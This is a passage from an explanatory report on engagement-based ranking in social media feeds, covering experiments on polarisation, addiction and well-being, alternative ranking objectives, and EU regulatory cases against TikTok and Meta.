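None of the three experiments isolates the effect of ranking by engagement. Piccardi and colleagues showed that polarizing posts affect people, but in their data these posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. Political posts as a whole got more engagement than other posts, so ranking by engagement could still spread polarizing posts by promoting political posts in general.

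X's ranking in 2023 also used more than predicted engagement. For instance, it favoured paying subscribers. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their results may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. In their data, the change in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently to ranking from people who hadn't. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age and education but couldn't rule out differences in personality.

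The result shows that a company can change people's opinions through a feed, whether or not it intends to. A shift to the right isn't in itself a harm to the user, though.

### How much use is against people's own wishes?

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues described earlier, people keep scrolling past the point where, on reflection, they would want to stop. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) estimates how much of people's use roughly fits this description. It defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use it more than they would have chosen in advance.

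In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They then tested each part of the definition separately.

To measure habits, researchers paid a random group of people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Using the apps less for a while evidently made people want them less, since their use was still 19 minutes a day lower than the control group's in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

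To measure self-control problems, they let another random group set daily time limits for each app. In most cases people couldn't override a limit immediately, and a change took effect only the next day. Nobody was required or paid to set a limit, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they could simply decide to stop.

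The researchers then used a mathematical model to estimate what would happen in the long run if people had no self-control problems. They assumed that the limits had removed these problems completely, which gives a direct effect of 22 minutes. But using the apps less today also weakens the habit, which reduces use later. Their final estimate is what you would get if each minute saved eventually led to another 0.54 minutes saved:

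22 + 12 + 6.5 + 3.5 + … ≈ 48 minutes a day

This chain simplifies their model, but it shows why the long-run figure is more than double the direct effect. The 48 minutes are 31% of the time people spent on the six apps. If the limits removed only some of people's self-control problems, the true figure would be higher.

People varied widely around this average. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) about the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The brief puts the resulting loss at about $20 billion a year across American social media users. It also cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. People can therefore use an app too much by their own standards and still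 be better off with it than without it.

The 31% doesn't measure the share of use that engagement ranking causes, because the experiment changed how long people used the apps and left the ranking alone. One of the six "apps" was the web browser, and people might overuse a chronological feed too. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's ranking raised an index of engagement by 0.14 SD, so ranking adds some use, but they didn't ask people whether they regretted it.

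The experiment also has weaknesses. Participants had answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and the pandemic had increased screen time. The surveys guided people through setting their limits, and the researchers expect the feature alone would have had less effect. On the other hand, the estimate rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population. The experiment also took place before much of the growth in short videos, which may be harder to stop watching.

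### Does using social media less make people happier?

Self-control problems could waste people's time without making them feel much worse. In the same experiment, the people paid to cut their use scored 0.09 SD higher on a well-being index. Access to time limits raised the index by 0.04 SD, which wasn't statistically significant. The improvement came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither group reported significantly more happiness or life satisfaction, or less anxiety or depression. The 2026 brief puts 0.09 SD at roughly 25–40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help and individual therapy.

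Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) reported two large trials in which one group deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election, while a control group did so for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. Reason (2025) pointed out that the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes.

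Because the control groups also left for a week, these trials measured the benefit of staying away for five more weeks. They would have missed a benefit that comes mostly in the first week or one that takes months to build up.

Reviews that combine many smaller trials reach conflicting conclusions. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson's 2024 review of 27 experiments found an average effect no different from zero, according to The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025). The same article reports that a review of ten studies, *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), also found no effect. But *The effects of social media restriction* (2025), which covered 32 articles and 5,544 people, found a small but significant improvement.

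*Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint from June 2026, reports larger benefits. Using social media less raised well-being by 0.36 SD and lowered anxiety by 0.19 SD and stress by 0.15 SD. The well-being estimate is very uncertain (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.63). For several outcomes, more than 75% of the variation between studies came from real differences between them rather than chance, so the average may not describe any particular group of people well.

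Some of the conflict may come from combining breaks of different lengths. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed Ferguson's data because his review hadn't considered how long each break lasted. They concluded in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* that the breaks did help. The 2026 preprint likewise found that longer breaks reduced depressive symptoms more, and that anxiety improved more among heavier users.

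Expectations are harder to deal with because people know they are taking a break, as they did in the trials without notifications. The trials in the 32-article review were also small, with an average of about 170 people per article, and journals may be less likely to publish small trials that find no effect. Both problems would make the published benefits look too large. The large deactivation trials found effects of about 0.05 SD, far below 0.36 SD.

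The average benefit of using social media less is therefore probably real but small, at least for adults over a few weeks. The preprint goes much further, suggesting that a short-term reduction worldwide could plausibly relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms and 15.4% of cases of anxiety symptoms. That estimate applies results from volunteers to everyone, and the studies behind it varied widely. Better evidence may come from *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, a plan for a two-week trial with more than 8,000 people in 23 countries.

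These trials all tested the effects of how much people use social media. Testing the effect of ranking requires changing the ranking and then measuring well-being. Gauthier and colleagues did this by switching X's ranking on or off, and found no significant effect on well-being. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's anger and sadness by altering the ranking, but the effects had disappeared by the end of the experiment. The evidence that ranking itself makes people unhappy is therefore weaker than the evidence that heavy use does.

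### What changes when everyone uses the same platform?

Felton (2026) argues that the main weakness of the published trials is that they change individual users' feeds, or have individuals quit, while everyone else behaves as before. They measure what happens when someone quits while most of their friends stay, but critics of social media are mostly concerned with what happened when nearly all American teenagers joined.

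Suppose that quitting Instagram would give Saanvi three points of well-being through extra time and sleep, but she would lose four because her friends arrange everything there. A trial that paid only her to quit would correctly measure a net loss of one point. That result would not hold if all her friends quit with her, because they would make their plans elsewhere and each could gain three points.

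Individual trials can also exaggerate the benefit of quitting. If only Saanvi leaves Instagram, friends who stay can pass on news and invitations from it, but they couldn't do that if everyone left. So we can't tell from network effects alone whether the trials' estimates are too low or too high.

There is some evidence that estimates of the harm are too low. A 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues cites research by Bursztyn and colleagues in which social media seemed to benefit its users when only they were considered, but did net harm once the researchers counted the costs to people who didn't use it. Deseret News (2026), summarising the World Happiness Report, describes a sample of American college students in which most wished that social media platforms did not exist but used them because others did. The students haven't experienced a world without these platforms, so their wish is better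 evidence that they feel trapped than that they would be happier in such a world.

The 31% estimate could also be too low because the model behind it treats each person separately and leaves out network effects. If Juan scrolls and posts more than he means to, his friends have more to read and more reason to stay online, so their habits grow too.

Experiments on ranking, like the A/B tests discussed earlier, mostly miss changes in what creators write. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, the chronological tweets came from people who'd had years to learn what Twitter's ranking rewarded. If they had learned to write angrier tweets, as the complaints to Facebook suggest some authors do, both feeds would contain more anger, and comparing them would understate the ranking's effect.

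### Why is the evidence on adolescents disputed?

Much of the public concern is about teenagers, but most of the experiments involved adults. Every study in the 32-article review used college students or other adults, with an average age of 23. Participants in the digital addiction experiment were 34 on average. Its main effects were similar for people under 30, but the researchers say their data can't directly show the effects on anyone under 18.

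Effects may be larger at younger ages, because experience influences the brain unusually strongly during puberty and some teenagers use social media far more than the adults in these trials. The World Happiness Report (2026) cites a survey in which a quarter of American 13- and 14-year-olds were on social media for seven or more hours a day. Teenagers may also benefit more from social media, particularly if they have few people like themselves nearby.

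In a chapter of that report, Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, argue that the harm is severe, widespread and large enough to show up in whole populations. They base this on seven kinds of evidence:

- surveys of young people
- surveys of parents, teachers and clinicians
- companies' internal documents
- studies that compare people at one point in time
- studies that follow people over time
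- experiments in which people reduce their use
- natural experiments, where some outside event changes who can use social media

This is a reasonable way to argue when no single method is decisive, because the methods have different weaknesses. But seven kinds of evidence amount to fewer than seven independent confirmations if several share a weakness. Surveys record what people believe about the effects of social media, and public debate can influence those beliefs. The experiments in which people reduce their use are mostly the adult trials described above.

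Comparisons between heavy and light users can't show on their own whether heavy use lowers well-being. According to Deseret News, a study of 15-year-olds in 47 countries found that those who used social media for more than seven hours a day had much lower well-being than those who used it for less than an hour. Heavy use may have made them unhappy, but unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online, and a difficult home life could cause both. Following the same teenagers over time helps to show which came first, but it can't rule out that something else caused both.

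In the deactivation trials, the improvement after leaving Instagram seemed to come from women under 25. This finding needs to be confirmed in a new trial because the analysis was exploratory: the researchers looked at many subgroups without predicting the result.

School phone restrictions come closer to the experiment both sides would want, because they affect teenagers and their friends together. The 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues cites several recent studies in which such restrictions improved students' well-being or academic performance. These studies can't settle whether ranked feeds harm users, though, because a phone ban also removes games, messages and the distraction of having a phone in class, and students can go back to the same feeds after school.

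## What can a platform optimise instead of engagement?

The simplest replacement for engagement ranking is a chronological feed, but the experiments described above give little reason to think it would make users better off. It also makes people use platforms much less. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram in the 2020 election experiment. On Twitter, people in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

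Most proposals still rank items by a score but change what the score estimates. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed several of them after a workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. Some of their claims rest on what unnamed companies told the group, which outsiders can't check, but they also cite published studies and leaked documents.

### Inferring value from what people do

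Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treated value as a hidden cause of behaviour, much as a doctor treats an infection as the hidden cause of symptoms. In their model of Twitter notifications, a variable V is 1 if the person valued the notification and 0 if not. The system would then rank by

P(V = 1 | everything the person did)

Nobody observes V, the value to the user, so the model needs an anchor, which is an action that the designer assumes is related to V in a particular way. The researchers chose "See less often", a control in Twitter's notifications tab, and assumed that nobody clicks it on a notification they value. A like would have been a worse anchor, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

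An example with invented numbers shows how the anchor helps. Suppose people click "See less often" on 5% of the notifications that they open but don't value, and on 1.2% of the notifications whose video they watch. All of the clicks in the second group came from people who didn't value the notification, so people didn't value 1.2 ÷ 5 = 24% of the notifications in that group and did value the other 76%.

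The method makes three further assumptions about the anchor:

1. It carries some information about value, whatever else the person did.
2. No other recorded action depends on it, since it is usually the last thing a person does with a notification.
3. It means the same whether or not the person opened the notification first.

The designer also has to specify correctly which actions lead to which. People often open a notification to judge it before they click "See less often". If the designer ignores this, the calculation uses the average rate of clicking "See less often" across all unvalued notifications, opened or not. If that rate were 1.6%, the designer would conclude from the same data that 1.2 ÷ 1.6 = 75% of people who watched the video didn't value the notification.

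Milli and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. The table shows the estimated probability that a person valued a notification, given one action. The starting probability was 50%.

| Action | Link from opening to "See less often" ignored | Link included |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked it in the notifications tab | 31.6% | 65.2% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 44.2% | 68.5% |
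| Watched the video | 25.4% | 77.2% |
| Clicked a link in the tweet | 32.0% | 83.6% |
| Replied | 57.0% | 93.2% |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 24.5% | 94.8% |

The full model also accounted for combinations of actions. A long session after someone opened a notification from the home screen implied a 90.6% chance of value. A long session after a click in the notifications tab implied only a 64.1% chance, because that person was already using Twitter. A weighted sum with one weight per action can't represent this difference.

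The weakest step is the estimate of how often people open notifications they don't value. Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with others that an algorithm had chosen, and assumed that people valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If people open 2% of the random notifications and 5% of the chosen ones, the model's estimate is that they open 8% of those they value, since the average of 2% and 8% is 5%. But the researchers warn that an algorithm trained on clicks may have chosen notifications that people open more often but don't value more. If so, the model would treat the extra opens from clickbait as evidence of value.

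The high figure for replies is also suspicious, given later evidence from X that people reply to posts that clash with their values. Someone who replies in anger may not want to see fewer such posts, and the anchor can't detect a person who enjoys the argument but regrets it afterwards. Milli and colleagues checked whether the inferences made sense together, and declined to judge a measure of value by engagement. They didn't compare the estimates with users' own answers, so we don't know how accurate the 93.2% is.

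### Asking a few people and predicting the rest

A platform can ask people whether they valued a post and train a model to predict everyone else's answers, as YouTube does with star ratings. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used surveys about individual posts. Unlike buttons such as "see less", surveys cover posts that the platform chooses at random, so the few people who press buttons constantly don't dominate the data.

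The predictions are weak, though. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model explained about 4% of the variation. Accuracy also differed between subjects, such as cats and politics, and between users.

Survey answers also depend on the wording of the question. On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5, so asking whether a post was "worth your time" hardly separates good posts from excellent ones. YouTube once offered options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out. Several platforms tried different wordings until they found a question whose answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can use an innocuous question to justify demoting posts it already wanted to demote. A survey question chosen this way is poor evidence that users agree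 with the demotion.

Surveys can still improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey as a factor in ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models predicted long-term use, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

Kuaishou has since published a test of its one-tap questionnaire. Because clicks and viewing times far outnumber survey answers, Li and colleagues trained a small, separate part of the model on the answers alone. They then trained the main model to rank videos that people called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Viewing time rose by about half a percent.

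The gains are modest, but the satisfaction figures directly measure what the method was meant to improve. The questionnaire appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so it misses people who leave at once, perhaps because the opening misled them. Satisfaction and viewing time also rose together, so the test doesn't show what Kuaishou would do if a change raised one and lowered the other.

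Other work on satisfaction still judges success by engagement. *MTRec* (2025) notes that a click doesn't prove satisfaction, but cites a 7% rise in viewing time on a short-video platform as evidence of better recommendations. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) tries to correct bias in satisfaction labels. Its live tests measured retention, viewing time and actions such as likes, all of which it classes as satisfaction metrics. Both systems may have satisfied people more, but a system that made videos harder to stop watching could have produced the same results.

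Survey questions about a platform as a whole are less useful for ranking, because ordinary changes barely affect the answers. Facebook's 2018 switch to meaningful social interactions raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5%. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about the change and found no difference in general well-being compared with a group that had gone six months without the change.

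### Rating the post itself

A post's quality score is the same for every viewer. Paid raters or a model trained on their ratings may assign it. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares knowledge and advice.

The best evidence for quality scores comes from a Facebook experiment that removed some of them from the ranking for a random group of users. The largest change was removing the scores for clickbait and for pages that exist mainly to show advertising. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Similarly, when YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

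A team that trusted the one-month result would have dropped Facebook's defences against clickbait. However, the published account does not include the size of the later fall in activity, so the long-term benefit of keeping the defences may be small.

Quality scores reflect the company's definition of quality, which users may not share. A platform can rely less on that definition by looking at who engages with a post. In a 2020 study, Facebook found that comments that drew engagement from people of different politics tended to be much better than comments popular with one side. Ranking by this kind of agreement is called bridging. It is probably harder to game than a count of likes, since one faction can't raise a post's ranking by itself.

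Some users try to game the signals that count against a post by reporting or blocking accounts to reduce those accounts' reach, sometimes in coordinated groups. Platforms respond by capping the effect of reports or by giving each user who reports a trust score.

### Choosing metrics that predict the long term

A team needs a metric to decide whether a change worked, whatever goes into the score. Companies often have a north star metric, a long-term measure of success such as daily active users. But most changes affect it too little to detect in a two-week test, so teams look for metrics that respond quickly and predict changes in the north star metric.

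Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, compared 70 metrics across more than 300 past experiments on a large recommender system. They measured how often each metric changed significantly (its sensitivity) and how closely its early changes matched later changes in daily users. The more sensitive metrics tended to match those later changes less closely.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine both properties in one number:

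quality = r ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

Here r is the correlation between a change's true effect on the proxy and its true effect on the north star. Noise is the variance that comes from chance differences between the test groups, and signal is the variance of the true effects on the proxy from one experiment to another. If effects follow bell curves centred on zero, the proxy points in the right direction with probability

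1/2 + arcsin(quality) ÷ π

Suppose a team can judge a change by early daily users, with r = 0.9, or by clicks, with r = 0.5. In a test with a million users, noise ÷ signal is 8 for daily users and 0.5 for clicks. Ten times as many users cut both ratios to a tenth. (All these figures are invented.)

| Users in the test | Quality of daily users | Right direction | Quality of clicks | Right direction |
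|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.30 | 60% | 0.41 | 63% |
| 10 million | 0.67 | 73% | 0.49 | 66% |
| 100 million | 0.87 | 83% | 0.50 | 67% |

Clicks are the better guide in the smallest test because the figure for daily users is mostly noise. Daily users are the better guide in the larger tests, where more data improves clicks little because their main problem is a weak relationship with the long-term outcome. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore choose a different weighted mix of metrics for each experiment size.

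Estimating r requires correcting for chance differences between the groups in past tests. If one group happens to contain keener users, it will show both more clicks and more daily users even if the change being tested did nothing, which makes the two metrics seem more closely related than they are.

On 307 real experiments, the mix of metrics reached a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric. By the formula above, the mix would point in the right direction only about 60% of the time. That figure includes many changes with almost no effect. Teams usually act only on significant results, which should be more reliable.

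Zito and colleagues report better results for significant changes. They kept only combinations of metrics that could not be made more sensitive without reducing agreement, picked one as a proxy, and tracked it in more than 500 later experiments. The proxy changed significantly 8.5 times as often as short-term daily users. When long-term daily users changed significantly, the proxy detected the change 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for short-term daily users, and it never moved in the opposite direction. In their other analyses, the proxy moved in the opposite direction in less than 1% of experiments.

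By the same figures, though, long-term daily users showed no significant change in at least three-quarters of the experiments where the proxy did. Launching whenever the proxy improved would still have raised daily users on average, but any single launch might have had no effect. The "long term" was also the last week of a 30-day experiment, and 30 days is too short to detect effects like those in Facebook's two-year test.

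A team can measure the north star metric directly in a large experiment, but it then has to decide how much weight to still give the proxy. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) gives the proxy more weight the more closely effects on it have tracked effects on the north star in the past. It also recommends running more and smaller experiments when the proxy is excellent, and fewer, larger ones when it is poor.

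All these methods take the north star as given. People may return every day out of habit, as the digital addiction experiment showed, so a metric that accurately predicts daily users can reward changes that make an app harder to leave. A proxy can also stop working once teams aim at it, as in the earlier example of a notification sent every seventh day. Zito and colleagues refit theirs every five or six months and recommend withholding all launches that relied on it from one group of users, to check the launches' combined effect. Some metrics correlated with daily users but were too narrow for the final proxy, and they added these directly to the recommender's machine learning. They say this improved long-term experience, but it also made those metrics targets.

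### Ranking posts by what they contain

Language models allow a platform to judge a post by reading it, before anyone has reacted. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this on 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 American election. A browser extension changed what participants saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers left the feeds of a control group alone and assigned everyone else to one of five rankings:

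- raise posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning
- do the same and lower posts with insults, threats or moral outrage
- replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of the two parties
- replace political posts with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable
- add news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics

Together, the five rankings lowered an index of dislike between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Piccardi and colleagues found a similar result on X in a much shorter test.

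The result is only suggestive. The researchers had planned to examine ten outcomes, and this one passed only the usual 5% threshold. With ten outcomes, one could pass that threshold by chance. All five rankings moved the index in the same direction, but they were compared with the same control group, so the five results aren't independent.

Engagement changed little. People spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Outsiders increased time spent on X with rankings designed for another purpose, so X had not maximised it, if that was its goal.

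However, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD). Adding news reduced dislike between the parties by 0.044 SD, the largest effect of any ranking, but it also worsened reported experiences the most, by 0.068 SD. Stray and colleagues suggest that the news may have been upsetting, or that it displaced posts people valued. Well-being didn't change. A platform that adopted this ranking would make its users' experiences slightly worse in order to benefit society. Raising constructive posts and lowering hostile ones largely avoids this trade-off, since it reduced dislike by 0.042 SD without significantly worsening experiences.

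The extension worked only on desktop computers and changed only its users' feeds. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform changed its ranking for all users, because creators would have a reason to write more constructively. Creators might also learn to add a few compassionate phrases to posts they would have written anyway.

### Letting people say what they want

Language models also let users describe the feed they want. In *PILOT* (2025), a person asks for more or less of something in ordinary language, and a model turns the request into rules that take effect only after the person accepts them. According to *The Ranking Effect* (2025), the tool in *Alexandria* (Kolluri et al., 2025) lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness.

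Requests like these leave some cases unsettled. If Juan asks for less politics, he may not have considered whether that includes Saanvi's post about a plan to close their local school. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interview that helps people find such cases before the system builds the feed.

Designers still make many of the choices. *Bonsai* (2025) uses a language model to score each post against the user's preferences. A perfect match gets 10 points if it's for something the user always wants to see, and 6 or 7 if it's for something they want more often. The model also has instructions to include neutral posts liberally, to keep the feed varied. Juan didn't choose these point values, which are weights like those on likes and replies.

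Few people may end up using such tools. On most platforms, at most a few percent of people use any ranking control other than following accounts. Defaults make a large difference. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. On one platform, making controls more visible raised their use as much as tenfold. Some workshop participants still doubted that people who won't press a button would write whole sentences.

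However, a small number of active users can improve the feed for others. Facebook trained a model on people's use of simple negative controls, such as the X in the corner of a post, to predict what other people would dislike. Adding this prediction to the ranking raised "worth your time" scores by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. This is good evidence that a platform can learn from controls most people ignore, although people who use them may dislike different things from people who don't.

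Tests of how well a system follows users' requests can still use engagement as the measure. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for language models that rank feeds, includes tasks in which people tell an AI under a post what they want to see next. It checks feed rankings against what each person engaged with soon afterwards. If someone asks for less celebrity gossip but clicks on some the next evening, this kind of check could penalise a system for doing what they asked. Asking them a month later which feed they preferred would be a fairer test, but their answer could depend on the wording of the question and what they remembered.

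## What do regulators and courts require of engagement-driven design?

Companies have a commercial reason to prevent harm that drives users away, but much less reason to prevent harm to people who keep opening the app. In the ten-message example, this was the difference between sending four messages a day and two.

Competition makes it harder for a company to restrict its own app. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta argues that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another, and urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the limits it has accepted. Meta would benefit if they did, but the argument is plausible. A company that acted alone could lose advertising revenue while teenagers spent just as long on their phones.

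A law can require a platform to change what its ranking system optimises. It can also limit a feature, such as notifications at night, or require a switch that lets users decide.

### Europe's cases against TikTok and Meta

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

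On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached both duties. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system among the addictive features. The Commission argued that constant new content puts people into "autopilot mode", which research suggests may lead to compulsive use. It also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

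The Commission found that people could easily dismiss TikTok's existing screen-time tools, and that its parental controls took time and skill to set up. It said TikTok should change the basic design of the service, for example by phasing out infinite scroll, adapting the recommender, and adding effective breaks, including at night.

The evidence included TikTok's internal data and risk assessments, published research and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction. The announcement includes no figures for how much any feature increases use. The digital addiction experiment described earlier supports the claim that people use such apps more than they want to, but it didn't test infinite scroll or autoplay separately.

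TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Its owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the largest possible fine would be about $11 billion.

The Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram on 10 July 2026. It preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of the same four features and that its existing measures had failed to deal with those risks (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

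### The demand to stop using viewing time

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission turned to TikTok's algorithm. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more and more of a subject when a person shows interest in it. This can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

A Greek version of the announcement, advertising.gr's *Προειδοποίηση της Κομισιόν προς το TikTok για τις επιπτώσεις του αλγορίθμου του*, describes how TikTok's system treats repeatedly watching or liking videos about weight loss as interest and recommends more. The Commission also found that the system gives viewing time priority over a person's choice to see less of something, so tapping "not interested" may not change the feed enough.

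In an example with invented numbers, a feed gives a video 10 points for a like and 0.02 points for each second of expected viewing.

| | Chance of a like | Expected viewing | Score | After Juan taps "not interested" in sad videos (−0.4) | The same, without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad video | 2% | 60 seconds | 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Cooking video | 6% | 15 seconds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

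Juan's tap lowers the sad video's score, but the video still ranks first because he would probably watch it for a minute. It falls behind the cooking video once the feed stops counting viewing time.

According to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026), the Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to recommend videos, rely more on what users explicitly say they want, make its controls easier to use and test its algorithm regularly. The first two changes would alter the recommender's objective or the signals behind it, which goes further than asking for breaks in scrolling. A senior EU official acknowledged that the Commission was targeting TikTok's engagement-based business model.

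Dropping viewing time wouldn't necessarily end rabbit holes, since a teenager's likes can also lead to more videos about weight loss. It might create new problems too. YouTube adopted watch time because counting views had rewarded misleading titles. Clickbait may matter less on TikTok, where videos play without a click, but without viewing time its feed would depend more on likes and comments. Facebook's experience suggests that rewarding comments can favour arguments.

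TikTok rejected the November findings too. In a statement quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, it said the Commission had distorted how the platform works and that TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

### How strong is the legal basis?

Articles 34 and 35 cover recommender systems and risks to mental well-being, but they don't ban infinite scroll or specify which signals a feed may use. The Commission therefore has to show that TikTok assessed the risks badly and that its measures don't work. TikTok can dispute both points, or argue that a less drastic change would be enough. Isola sees the case as an example of wider difficulties in enforcing the duty to assess risks.

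Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that the EU needs binding design requirements instead of quick fixes. She cites two Amnesty International studies that documented how TikTok can draw children who engage with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. The studies are good evidence of what the feed can show a child, but measuring how much the videos worsen a child's health requires a comparison with similar children who didn't see them.

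*Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that strict rules could remove features that many people use responsibly and could push vulnerable users towards less safe services. It recommends treating features, users and situations differently according to risk.

All three sets of findings are preliminary. TikTok can now examine the Commission's files and reply in writing. It could also offer changes, as it did to close an earlier DSA case about advertising transparency, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). The same report, published on 8 November, counts five times that the Commission has accused TikTok of breaking EU rules, and no fines so far. The possible fine of up to $11 billion is a weaker deterrent if TikTok doubts it will have to pay.

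### What would the KIDS Act change?

In September 2026, the Commission proposed more specific rules for minors in the EU KIDS Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can still change or reject the proposal. Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act* estimates that it could take 12 months or more to become law.

Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, explains that the Act would turn some of the Commission's existing guidelines for protecting minors into binding rules. Article 9 would forbid social media and video platforms from using designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Its examples include:

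- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications designed to pull minors back to the service
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- streaks and similar features that penalise people for staying away

Under the wording "intended or likely", a regulator wouldn't have to prove what a company's managers intended. The rule on notifications could also cover much of current practice. Instagram's digest system, for example, chose whom to notify by predicting how much a digest would raise the chance of a visit. If a company used such a system for minors, its own experiments could show that it had designed the notifications to bring people back.

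The Brussels Times' *New EU plan seeks sweeping restrictions on under-18s’ use of social media* reports that the Act would also prohibit push notifications during sleeping hours, let minors tune or reset their recommendations, and ban recommendation feeds based on profiling. Outlook India's *EU Proposes KIDS Act To Restrict Social Media Access For Under-15s* describes restrictions on these feeds rather than a ban, and reports that recommender systems for children would have to prioritise safety and well-being. That requirement would directly change the systems' objective, although platforms would still have to decide how to measure well-being.

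The Act would also limit access by age. Children under 13 could not have their own accounts, and those aged 13 and 14 could have only supervised accounts, limited to an hour a day. From 15, teenagers could open accounts themselves, but the design rules would cover them until they turned 18.

Unlike in the TikTok cases, the largest platforms would have to explain in advance how they would comply, in a plan sent to the Commission and an independent auditor within 30 days of the rules starting to apply. If the Commission later suspected a breach, it would have to finish its investigation within 90 days.

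### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. This consumer law would cover adults as well as minors, and businesses well beyond social media. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes it as a replacement for the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, with nearly twenty new obligations for digital services.

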